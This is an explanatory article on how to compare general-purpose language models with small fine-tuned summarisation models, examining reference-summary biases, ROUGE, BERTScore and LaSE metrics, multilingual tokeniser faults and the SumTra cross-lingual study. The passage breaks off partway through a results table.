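# Do General-Purpose Language Models Lack Task-Specific Capability Compared with Small Fine-Tuned Models, and How Should the Gap Be Measured?

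## What is being compared, and what "task-specific capability" can mean

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a long text while keeping its main information. Older systems were mostly extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the document and joined them together. Abstractive systems generate new sentences, and neural language models have made this the usual approach. In cross-lingual summarisation, the summary is in a different language from the document, so the program has to condense and translate at the same time.

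Two kinds of model can produce such a summary. One is a small model, with at most around a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that has been trained further on examples of this exact task. The other is a much larger general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, which is given the document and a written instruction. In comparisons from 2022 to 2024, the small models often scored higher, and some researchers took this to show a limit on what the large ones can do. *SumTra* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2024) concluded that ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model "lack the task-specific capability" of a small model with a little training. That phrase can express at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

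### The small model and the large one

The small models in this literature are mostly sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder reads the whole document and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses those vectors to write the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. BART works in English, while mBART-50 and mT5 cover many languages. The usual versions have roughly 0.3 to 1 billion parameters, though Parnell and colleagues chained two copies of mBART-50 for a total of 1.2 billion. Developers first pretrain all of these models on ordinary text by damaging passages, for instance by masking parts of them, and training the model to restore what is missing.

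A model fresh from that stage has absorbed a great deal about language, but nothing has yet pushed it to summarise. Fine-tuning does. The experimenter takes pairs of a document *x* and a reference summary *y*, the stored summary that counts as the right answer, and adjusts the weights so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reference. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. Nothing in the formula separates content from manner. If the references are one sentence long and begin with a place name, the weights move towards single sentences that begin with place names, along with whatever the model picks up about choosing the important facts.

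A general-purpose model usually has only a decoder, and it goes through more stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then applies much the same loss to many kinds of written requests, each paired with a good response. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes further training for reasoning models, which combines fine-tuning on worked chains of reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

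So both models were trained further after pretraining. The large model was trained to give responses that suit a huge range of users and requests, while BART was fine-tuned to match the conventions of one collection of summaries.

### Two meanings of "few-shot"

In zero-shot testing, a model receives an instruction and the document, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task by the experimenter. "Few-shot" has two common meanings. People who work with small models generally mean k-shot fine-tuning, in which they update the weights on k examples before testing. Parnell and colleagues use the term this way for models they trained on 50, 100 or 1,000 examples. People who work with large models generally mean k-shot prompting, also known as in-context learning, in which they put k worked examples before the new document and don't update the weights. These examples affect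 the model only while they are in the prompt. In summarisation prompts, k tends to be small because each example includes a whole article.

A results table that lists "ChatGPT, zero-shot" beside "mBART-50, few-shot" may therefore compare a model that got no examples with one that trained on a thousand. Even a "zero-shot" system may have had some relevant training. Parnell and colleagues use the term for a version of their pipeline that had no training on cross-lingual pairs, although they had already trained its summarising half on English articles and summaries from the same dataset.

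### Where the reference summaries come from

Hardly anyone writes summaries by the hundred thousand for the benefit of researchers. The large datasets harvest them from websites where editors had already put something summary-like beside an article or at the top of it. Five of them recur in this literature:

- CNN/DailyMail: English news articles, with the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article joined up as the reference.
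- XSum: English BBC articles, with the first line as the reference and the rest as the input.
- XL-Sum: about a million BBC articles in 44 languages, with the bold paragraph of one or two sentences at the top as the reference.
- CrossSum: 1.68 million samples in more than 1,500 language pairs, built by joining an XL-Sum article to the summary of a matching article in another language.
- WikiLingua: how-to articles instead of news, also with pairs across languages.

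*CrossSum* (Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues, 2021) automatically paired summaries in different languages by comparing their meanings and keeping the closest matches. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of the pairs and accepted 95.67% of them.

Reference summaries of this kind can contain information that a reader could not infer from the article. In *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) had two annotators read each of several hundred article-summary pairs and mark any summary with such information. At least one annotator marked 37% of the English XL-Sum summaries, 72% of those in XSum and 25% of those in CNN/DailyMail. Most of the additions in XL-Sum were small, such as a first name, a job title or a spelt-out acronym. One summary had "President-elect Joe Biden" where the article never gave the name Joe.

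CNN/DailyMail summaries also stay much closer to the article's wording than XSum summaries do. About 53% of the two-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail summaries are absent from the article, compared with 83% in XSum. The instruction "summarise this article" does not specify which style will score better on the test, but a model learns this from fine-tuning on the collection.

### Three claims in one phrase

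Suppose a local newspaper has an archive in which every article has a summary in house style, with the town in capitals followed by one clause in the present tense. One article reports that the council of Eastmere voted seven to four to close the swimming pool in March because a new roof would cost £2 million. The archive's summary is "EASTMERE: Council shuts pool over £2m roof bill." A small model fine-tuned on 4,000 article-summary pairs from the archive writes "EASTMERE: Council closes swimming pool in March." A general-purpose model, asked only for a summary, writes three accurate sentences that give the vote, the date and the cost. Its summary is arguably more useful than the small model's, but it matches the archive's summary less closely.

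The table shows how the comparison might continue. The scores are invented and measure closeness to the references on a scale of 0 to 100. In the middle column, s(M, p, D) is the score of model M under prompt p after training on D. G is the general-purpose model, F is the small one, p₀ is the prompt the experimenter happened to use, and D is the 4,000 pairs. F always gets its fixed input format, so the notation omits its prompt.

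| What "G lacks the capability" means | In symbols | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores lower as released | s(G, p₀, no training) < s(F, D) | 22 | 40 |
| It scores lower under the best prompt found | maxₚ s(G, p, no training) < s(F, D) | 33 | 40 |
| It still scores lower after the same training | s(G, p₀, D) < s(F, D) | 44 | 40 |

In this example, the general-purpose model does worse than the small model as released, narrows the gap when a prompt explains the house style and shows a few samples, and does better after the same training. The claim in the top row is therefore true of the general-purpose model, but the claim in the bottom row is false. Someone who measured only the top row and concluded that the model lacks the capability to summarise local news would be wrong, though they would be right to choose the small model for immediate use.

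As-released performance is worth measuring, and it is mostly what matters to an office that cannot train a model. Problems arise when someone uses a score from one row to support a conclusion about another. The best-prompt claim is also hard to establish, because it concerns the highest score over every possible prompt, and an experimenter tries perhaps five or ten. A low score then shows only that nobody has found a good prompt yet.

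Comparing models after equal training, also known as train-before-test, removes much of the uncertainty about style. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model, whose success may come from something the training added. The number of training examples helps to show whether it does. Fifty pairs can teach a model that summaries start with a town in capitals, but can hardly teach it to read English and pick out the point of a council meeting. If fifty pairs close the gap, the most likely explanation is that the released model could already summarise and lacked only the format. If closing it takes a hundred thousand, the case for an existing ability is much weaker. If the general-purpose model had stayed at 36 in the bottom row, that would have been real evidence of a deficit, provided that the training settings suited it as well as they suited the small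 model.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem with infants and animals long before it arose with language models. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) urges people who compare humans with machines to borrow a distinction that Noam Chomsky brought into linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that competence differs. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract prevented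 him from speaking, but he still never acquired the syntax.

Firestone finds the same two outcomes among image-recognition networks, where training removed one apparently deep difference from human vision but not another. Many networks called a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, but networks trained on images in which texture did not indicate the category relied on shape instead. Nine networks stayed at or near chance, even after training, on problems that require judging whether two simple shapes are the same. On one of these problems, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples, while people need about six.

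To compare humans and machines fairly, Firestone advises putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the human, or, where neither makes sense, giving each a version of the task that suits it. When comparing two language models, the first thing to equalise is what each has had the chance to learn about the references.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case very similar to the summarisation one. Researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Many summarisation comparisons have the same design as the original test, with a fine-tuned mBART-50 in place of the people.

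Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the format of a test matters by itself. They took 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with no training beyond pretraining, and tested each ability in a more demanding format and a less demanding one. For grammar, the demanding format showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct, 1 or 2. The easier format asked no question and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Word prediction got a similar pair of tests. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the model had to write out an answer in the demanding format and choose from fixed options in the easier one.

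The less demanding format generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This interaction with model size was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not for "reflective" puzzles, which have a tempting wrong answer. One model family, Pythia, mostly did not show the pattern. A single 7-billion-parameter model was also tested at ten points during its training, on one reasoning task and on word prediction, and its ability was detectable earlier with the easier format.

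None of these tasks was summarisation, and the smaller models were affected most, so the result does not directly account for a large chat model's low score. If anything, it suggests that a large model should understand instructions well, though size does not help much with a convention that the prompt never mentions.

People can reasonably disagree about whether such a convention is only an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary when it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. The capitals in EASTMERE are auxiliary if the ability is "write an accurate short account of this article". They are part of the task if the ability is "write what this newspaper prints above its articles", and the general-purpose model did that task badly. Papers that discuss task-specific capability seldom specify which kind of ability they mean, and readers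 cannot tell from the scores alone.

High scores can also mislead. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues first trained a model on CrossSum, many of its summaries were identical to the references. The training data contained the same stories in other languages with the same target summaries, which the model had memorised, so the researchers had to split the dataset again. Editing the input is a simple check for memorisation. If we change the pool's closing month in the Eastmere article from March to June, a model that is summarising the article should no longer write March.

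## How ROUGE, BERTScore and their multilingual versions score a summary

Most of the evidence about small fine-tuned models and general-purpose ones consists of automatic scores, which a program computes by comparing each output with its reference summary. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts shared words. BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares words using an encoder's vectors, so "closes" can raise the score because it is similar to "shuts". Researchers have known the weaknesses of such metrics for years. *References Matter* (2025) attributes their lasting popularity to simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and the relative ease of adapting them to other languages. In practice, the metrics often lack the last two advantages.

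### ROUGE by hand

Suppose a candidate summary has c words, its reference has r words, and m words match. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. ROUGE-1 then consists of three numbers:

precision P = m / c

recall R = m / r

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + r)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. For ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100.

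The archive's reference for the swimming pool story was "EASTMERE: Council shuts pool over £2m roof bill." A typical ROUGE program lowercases this and strips the punctuation and the pound sign, leaving eight words. The small model's summary, "EASTMERE: Council closes swimming pool in March", has seven words, and three of them ("eastmere", "council" and "pool") match. Precision is 3/7, recall is 3/8 and F1 is 6/15, or 0.40. Only one pair of neighbouring words matches ("eastmere council"), so the ROUGE-2 F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. The three matching words are in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.40.

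The table gives F1 for this summary and three others.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASTMERE: Council closes swimming pool in March. | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Swimming pool closes in March: Eastmere council. | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Local authority closes swimming baths because new roof would cost £2 million. | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EASTMERE: Council reopens pool over £2m roof bill. | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

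Moving the pool to the front changes only the ROUGE-L score. The "local authority" sentence correctly paraphrases the reference and gives the reason for the closure, which the small model left out. But "roof" is the only word it shares with the reference ("2m" and "2 million" don't match), so its ROUGE-1 score is a quarter of the small model's. The last candidate is false but gets by far the highest score.

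Fine-tuning on the archive can therefore raise a model's ROUGE score just by teaching it the archive's wording, such as "shut", "over" and "bill" in stories about councils. Length also affects the score, because each extra word that doesn't match the reference lowers precision, even if it is accurate.

### One name, several programs

Two programs can give different ROUGE scores to the same pair of texts if they differ in whether they apply a stemmer or how they treat sentences. A stemmer cuts endings off words so that "closed" matches "closes". Google Research's Python package *rouge-score 0.1.2* has two versions of ROUGE-L that treat sentences differently. One ignores line breaks and finds a single longest common subsequence for the whole text. The other treats each line as a sentence, compares every reference sentence with every candidate sentence and combines the matches.

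The choice of version can change the score a great deal. If the reference is "Council shuts pool. Roof needs £2m." and the candidate reverses the two sentences, the whole-text version matches only three of the six words in order and gives 0.50. The other version gives 1.00 if each sentence is on its own line. Papers have reported both versions as ROUGE-L.

Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a systematic review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Differences in evaluation protocol between papers also changed the results, and many researchers had used buggy nonstandard packages that produced wrong scores. Because authors seldom cite their scoring software, readers usually cannot tell which published scores are wrong.

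A gap of a point or two between scores from different papers therefore means very little. A comparison within one paper is safer if the researchers scored every system's output with the same code. Even then, a bug in that code can affect one system more than another if their outputs differ in script or layout.

### ROUGE outside English

ROUGE relies on a tokeniser to split text into words, and many ROUGE programs use one that works properly only for English. The default tokeniser in Google's package replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with spaces. English text loses only its punctuation, but the Turkish name "Türkiye" breaks into "t" and "rkiye", and a sentence in Arabic script disappears.

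In *ROUGE score problem*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and software), a user scored the Arabic for "Hello, how are you" against the Arabic for "Hello my friend, how are you". All four words of the shorter text occur in the longer one, which has five, so ROUGE-1 should be 8/9, or 0.89. The program returned 0.0 for every version of ROUGE. Another user blamed the tokeniser and posted a patch. Someone working in Persian still got zeros with the patch but got sensible scores from a different ROUGE library.

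Hugging Face's metric runs Google's code, as one of its developers explained in another thread (*Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*). A third library, TorchMetrics, imitates Google's package and by default replaces "non-alpha-numeric" characters with spaces, according to its *ROUGE Score* documentation. Those characters might include Arabic letters, which few users would guess from the description.

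Hasan and colleagues, who built XL-Sum, adapted Google's package for other languages. Researchers often call the resulting scores multilingual ROUGE, or mROUGE. The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove only the characters that the Unicode standard classes as punctuation. Letters of every script stay.
2. Split the text into words. For most languages, the program splits at spaces. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so for these four it uses a segmenter, a separate program that works out where the words begin and end.
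3. If the user asks for it, stem the words. The package has stemmers for 18 languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Turkish, Arabic and Russian.
4. Count matches and calculate precision, recall and F1 as for English.

*Multilingual ROUGE Scoring*, the guide to a port of this package, compares two Bengali versions of "nice to meet you" that differ only in whether "you" is informal or formal. Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83 even without stemming. A tokeniser limited to a–z and 0–9 would give a score of zero. Users can also add a segmenter or stemmer for a language that lacks one.

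mROUGE still doesn't make languages comparable with each other. When Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned a single mT5 model on all of XL-Sum, its ROUGE-1 was 47.17 in Japanese and 36.99 in English. They suspected that their Japanese segmenter cut the text into very small pieces, which match more easily than whole words. Amharic and Azerbaijani came out at 17.49 and 19.29. For these two, they mainly blamed the small number of training examples, but they had also found no reliable stemmer for either language. A low score in one language may therefore have nothing to do with how well the model writes it.

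### The Pashto zeros

Park, Hwang and Lee (2024) may have run into a fault of this kind in *Low-Resource Cross-Lingual Summarization through Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with zero, one or two examples to summarise English articles from CrossSum in six other languages, and fine-tuned an mT5 model for comparison. In Pashto, the three prompted models scored exactly 0.0 on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L in every setting. Park and colleagues wrote that all models had failed to generate meaningful summaries, and took this as a sign of the limits of current approaches for languages like Pashto.

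The paper's own results contradict "all models", since the fine-tuned mT5 scored 20.12 on ROUGE-1, 4.62 on ROUGE-2 and 17.55 on ROUGE-L for the same language pair. Only the prompted models scored zero, so anyone who takes those zeros at face value will see a very large gap in favour of the small fine-tuned model.

But even terrible summaries in Pashto should score above zero, because almost any two Pashto passages share a few very common short words, such as the one for "of". A score of exactly 0.0 means that either the models wrote almost nothing in Pashto script in any of the nine settings, or the scoring program discarded the Pashto text.

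The Gujarati and Marathi results look odd in a similar way. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4's ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores were 1.50, 0.0 and 1.50 in Gujarati and 1.35, 0.0 and 1.35 in Marathi. A tokeniser that keeps only a–z and 0–9 would produce this pattern, because it would delete everything in a Gujarati summary except the occasional number or name in Latin letters. If only one such token matches, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are equal and ROUGE-2 is zero. Pashto writers often use Arabic-script digits, which the tokeniser would also delete, so there might be nothing left to match.

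The mT5 scores are the main evidence against this explanation. An English-only tokeniser could hardly give Pashto summaries a score of 20.12, so the explanation requires that Park and colleagues scored mT5 with different code. That is possible, because Hasan and colleagues publish their mT5 training scripts alongside their own ROUGE module. Using that module, they report a ROUGE-1 of 38.47 for a fine-tuned mT5 that summarises Pashto articles in Pashto, although the module has no stemmer or segmenter for Pashto.

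The models might also have answered in English. An English summary shares only numbers and Latin-script names with a Gujarati reference, so it would produce the same pattern even with a good tokeniser. At least one number in the table must be wrong. For GPT-3.5 with one example, the Burmese ROUGE-L is 1.55 and the ROUGE-1 is 0.58. ROUGE-L cannot exceed ROUGE-1, because every word in a common subsequence is also a shared word.

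Park and colleagues cite Lin's 2004 paper for ROUGE but name no package or settings, so a tokeniser fault could explain the zeros. Reading a few of the outputs and rescoring them with the XL-Sum package would probably settle the question. Without that check, the zeros are not evidence that GPT-4 could not summarise in Pashto.

### BERTScore

BERT is an encoder whose vector for a token depends on the surrounding words, so "bill" gets a different one in a story about a roof than in a story about a parliament. BERTScore runs the candidate and the reference through an encoder of this type and scales every vector to length 1. It then takes the cosine similarity of each candidate token with each reference token, which for vectors of length 1 is just their dot product. If the reference has n tokens with vectors r₁, …, rₙ and the candidate has k tokens with vectors c₁, …, cₖ, then

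R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

P = (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

and F1 combines the two as before. The matching is "greedy", in that every token takes the partner most similar to it, even if another token has already taken the same one. A related metric called MoverScore looks for the best alignment of the two texts as a whole.

Take the reference "council shuts pool" and the candidate "council closes baths today", with invented similarities:

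| | council | shuts | pool | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| council | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| closes | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| baths | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| today | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Precision is the average of the last column, 0.75. Recall is the average of the highest number under each reference word (0.95, 0.85 and 0.75), which is 0.85. F1 is about 0.80. ROUGE-1 would give this candidate 0.29, because only "council" matches.

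BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Each token gets the weight −log(q), where q is the share of reference texts that contain it. If "council", "shuts" and "pool" had weights of 1, 2 and 3, recall would be (0.95 + 2 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.75) / 6, or 0.82.

In the example, "today" has no counterpart in the reference but still adds 0.45 to the sum, because BERTScore counts each token's best match, however poor. Even unrelated words have a similarity well above zero, since the vectors of encoders like BERT tend to point in broadly similar directions. With some widely used encoders, two random sentences score above 0.8 on average, so a BERTScore of 0.85 can be only slightly higher than the score of a random pair.

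Baseline rescaling is meant to make the scores easier to read. The developers calculate the average score b of random sentence pairs and replace each score s with (s − b) / (1 − b). Random pairs then score near 0 and identical texts score 1. If b were 0.70, the F1 of 0.80 above would become 0.33. Rescaling stretches the gaps between scores by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two summaries scores higher.

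Raw scores from different encoders are not comparable because the baseline b differs between encoders. For example, a score of 0.90 from an encoder with a baseline of 0.85 rescales to 0.33, while a score of 0.76 from an encoder with a baseline of 0.60 rescales to 0.40. Even rescaled scores may not be fully comparable, since they can spread out differently above the baseline.

An encoder also has many layers, each with its own vectors. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, recommend layer 12 of one version of multilingual BERT for precision and layer 6 for recall. They recommend layer 4 for both in the base version of XLM-R, another multilingual encoder. Two papers that both report "BERTScore" can therefore have measured noticeably different things.

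The choice of encoder could also favour one of the systems being compared. For example, an experimenter might compare a fine-tuned mBART-50 with a chat model and use mBART-50's own encoder for BERTScore. If that encoder gives two foreign place names nearly the same vector, the fine-tuned model may well confuse them, because its decoder works from the same encoder's vectors, and BERTScore would hardly penalise the mistake. The chat model's mistakes aren't linked to the encoder in this way. The experimenter can easily check for this bias by rescoring all the summaries with an unrelated encoder and seeing whether the ranking changes.

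### LaSE

The median test set for a language pair in CrossSum has only 33 summaries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed LaSE (Language-agnostic Summary Evaluation) to get round this shortage. For Japanese articles with Bengali summaries, there are 34 test examples, but there are nearly 1,000 Japanese test articles with summaries in Japanese. LaSE can compare a Bengali output with a Japanese reference, so all of those articles become usable. The score is a product of three parts:

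LaSE = meaning similarity × language confidence × length penalty

An encoder called LaBSE turns each text into a single vector, and meaning similarity is the dot product of the two vectors. LaBSE is trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever language they are in. Language confidence is 1 if a language-identification program's best guess for the output is the requested language, and otherwise it is the probability the program gives to that language. The length penalty is 1 if the output is at most six words or tokens longer than the reference, and otherwise it is exp(1 − g / (r + 6)), where g is the length of the output and r that of the reference.

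BERTScore doesn't check the language, so with a multilingual encoder a good summary in the wrong language can still get a respectable score. LaSE also penalizes length much more heavily. If the general-purpose model's three sentences about the swimming pool came to 40 words, against a reference of eight, the penalty would limit the score to exp(1 − 40/14), or 0.16, even with perfect meaning similarity. At 20 words, the limit would be 0.65. A chat model will score badly because of length alone if nobody has told it to be brief.

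Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that LaSE is reliable because it correlates strongly with ROUGE. That correlation shows that the two metrics agree, but not that LaSE avoids ROUGE's mistakes. Using LaSE on CrossSum is also somewhat circular, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues used LaBSE to pair the dataset's summaries too, generally requiring a similarity above about 0.74. Any pair that LaBSE wrongly scored as similar may have ended up in the dataset, and LaSE would then repeat the error.

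### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually check a metric by having people rate a set of summaries and calculating the Pearson correlation, r, between the ratings and the metric's scores. An r of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in the ratings that a linear fit based on the scores accounts for, which is about half for r = 0.7 and only 4% for r = 0.2.

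Koto and colleagues made the first systematic check across languages. They took 135 documents in each of eight languages and collected summaries from two trained summarisers, one of them built on BERT. Three crowd workers per summary rated how much of its information was also in the reference (focus, a kind of precision) and how much of the reference's information was in the summary (coverage, a kind of recall). Averaged over the languages, the correlations were:

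| | Focus | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT (uncased) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore, a separate BERT for each language | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| One human rater against the others | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The averages combine very different results across languages. For focus, ROUGE-1 reached 0.88 in German but only 0.47 in Russian. Koto and colleagues recommended replacing ROUGE with BERTScore and concluded that the best metrics are more reliable than a single rater. Their test slightly favored BERTScore, because they chose its layers using the same ratings they later evaluated it on.

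More importantly, the raters compared two short texts for shared information, roughly as ROUGE and BERTScore do, and never judged the summaries against the articles. Koto and colleagues defend this design by arguing that earlier researchers validated metrics the same way, and that ratings based on whole articles are complicated to collect and often poor. They also argue that good summaries of the same document don't vary much in content. That may be true for two systems trained on the same dataset, but it is doubtful when one system is a chat model. The swimming pool story has a vote, a date, a cost and a cause, and reasonable summaries could include different ones.

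Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, had people read the articles. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to summarise 400 articles in each of eight languages. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness, meaning how well it captured the article's main ideas. The correlations with completeness were far lower than those of Koto and colleagues:

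| | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, multilingual BERT tokeniser | BERTScore, multilingual BERT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Yoruba | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Turkish | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Hebrew | −0.21 | 0.49 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

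COMET is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. Mondshine and colleagues adapted it to summaries by leaving out the source text. It did best in several languages, and they recommend moving from word overlap to metrics trained for evaluation, but COMET did not exceed 0.25 for completeness in any individual language.

These correlations might have been lower still on ordinary output. Mondshine and colleagues deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence, because the ratings in an earlier round had been too close together. The metrics were therefore partly detecting fairly crude damage. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how high any correlation can go.

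Mondshine and colleagues attribute the weak results for word overlap partly to grammar. In what they call high-fusional languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, one written word combines several grammatical parts without clear boundaries, so two texts can say the same thing in words that don't match. They report an overall correlation of −0.18 between ROUGE-L and completeness for this group, but the negative result comes entirely from Hebrew, where more complete summaries tend to get lower scores. In Arabic, the correlation is weakly positive, much as it is in Spanish or Chinese.

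For Hebrew, changing the tokeniser raises the figure from −0.21 to 0.49 on the same summaries and ratings. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how the program splits words, though it doesn't explain why Arabic is hardly affected. The Hebrew articles came from a different dataset, and the reported coherence ratings can't be right for a scale from 1 to 4. They average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but an average that high allows a standard deviation of only about 0.8. The raters may have used a different scale for Hebrew.

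Combining Hebrew and Arabic also distorts the group's correlations. For chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, the correlation with coherence is −0.46 for the group, but −0.21 for Hebrew alone and +0.09 for Arabic alone. A combined correlation can be lower than the correlation for either language when the languages differ in their average ratings and metric scores, and the Arabic summaries averaged only 2.6 for coherence.

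Human ratings in many languages are expensive, so some researchers have tried to reuse English ones. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) translated the texts in SummEval, a set of English summaries with human ratings, into seven languages. For coherence and relevance, the metrics' correlations with the English ratings could hold after translation. The results did not support the same conclusion for fluency and consistency.

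Recent work relies less on these metrics. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries in 24 languages. It included mROUGE and BERTScore but used an LLM judge as its main measure, because both metrics support only some of the languages. For instance, the XL-Sum package has no segmenter for Khmer, which is written without spaces between words.

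The low correlations that Mondshine and colleagues found are more relevant to general-purpose models, because their summaries came from prompted chat models and, outside Hebrew, their references came from the BBC. ROUGE-L's correlation was around 0.1 in most languages, so a chat model's closeness to a BBC summary is almost useless for judging how completely it covered the article. Averaging over a thousand articles would reduce the random error but would not remove a consistent bias toward the wording and length of the references.

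Neither Mondshine and colleagues nor Koto and colleagues measured how much the metrics favour fine-tuned models over prompted ones, because Koto and colleagues rated only two trained summarisers and Mondshine and colleagues rated only two chat models. A metric could rank the summaries within each pair perfectly and still score every fine-tuned summary above every chat model's summary, whatever readers thought of them.

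## The cross-lingual study that says chat models lack task-specific capability

A metric that consistently favours fine-tuned models is most misleading when a comparison relies on little else. Parnell and colleagues based their conclusion about task-specific capability on mROUGE, BERTScore and a few sample summaries. Their main aim was to produce decent summaries in languages with hardly any cross-lingual training examples. They built a small system called SumTra for this purpose and included two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and davinci-003, among the baselines. Davinci-003 is a GPT-3.5 model that follows instructions but is not tuned for conversation.

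### How SumTra works

SumTra returns to an older method in which one model summarises an English article in English and another translates the summary. Both models are copies of mBART-50. English summaries and translated sentences are plentiful, while English articles with Bengali summaries are rare, so training the two models separately is much easier than training one model for the whole task. But errors accumulate, because the translator sees only the summary and ordinary training gives the summariser no signal about how well its wording translates.

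That signal is missing because a summariser finishes each step by picking one token. Suppose "closes" has a probability of 0.7 and "shuts" 0.2. A tiny change in the weights leaves "closes" in front, so the translation stays the same and training has nothing to go on. Parnell and colleagues pass on a mixture instead. If **p**ⱼ is the list of probabilities that the summariser gives to every token in the vocabulary at position j, and **E** is the table of the translator's input vectors, the translator receives

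**e**ⱼ = **E** **p**ⱼ

which here is 0.7 times the vector for "closes", plus 0.2 times the vector for "shuts", plus small amounts of everything else. A slight change in the probabilities now moves **e**ⱼ slightly, and training can trace an error in the Bengali output back through the translator to the summariser's weights. This "soft" output requires both halves to share a vocabulary, hence the two copies of mBART-50.

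Fine-tuning on cross-lingual pairs minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = 0.99 × L(summariser) + 0.01 × L(whole pipeline)

The pipeline loss compares the final output with the reference in the target language. For the summariser's loss, Parnell and colleagues machine-translated each reference back into English and used the result as a target for the intermediate summary, to help keep it factually accurate. A version trained without this loss generated the false claim that Yahoo had been fined $250,000, when the US government had only threatened a fine. The summariser passed on soft outputs only during training. In the tests it passed on ordinary tokens, which did marginally better on the example the paper shows.

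The experiments cover 12 language pairs, all with English as the source. Six come from CrossSum (Spanish, French, Arabic, Ukrainian, Azerbaijani and Bengali) and six from WikiLingua (Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Thai and Indonesian). SumTra and plain mBART-50 each got 0, 50, 100 or 1,000 cross-lingual examples for fine-tuning.

### The claim against the scores

ChatGPT and davinci-003 had some of the lowest averages in the study. Parnell and colleagues say the two models lack a capability that "even a few-shot mBART-50 or SUMTRA model displays". The table gives the CrossSum averages over the six languages, with mROUGE (the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L) first in each cell and BERTScore second.

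| Cross-lingual examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50 | 0.40 / 25.97 | 0.48 / 26.38 | 3.74 / 37.68 | 13.19 / 56.35 |
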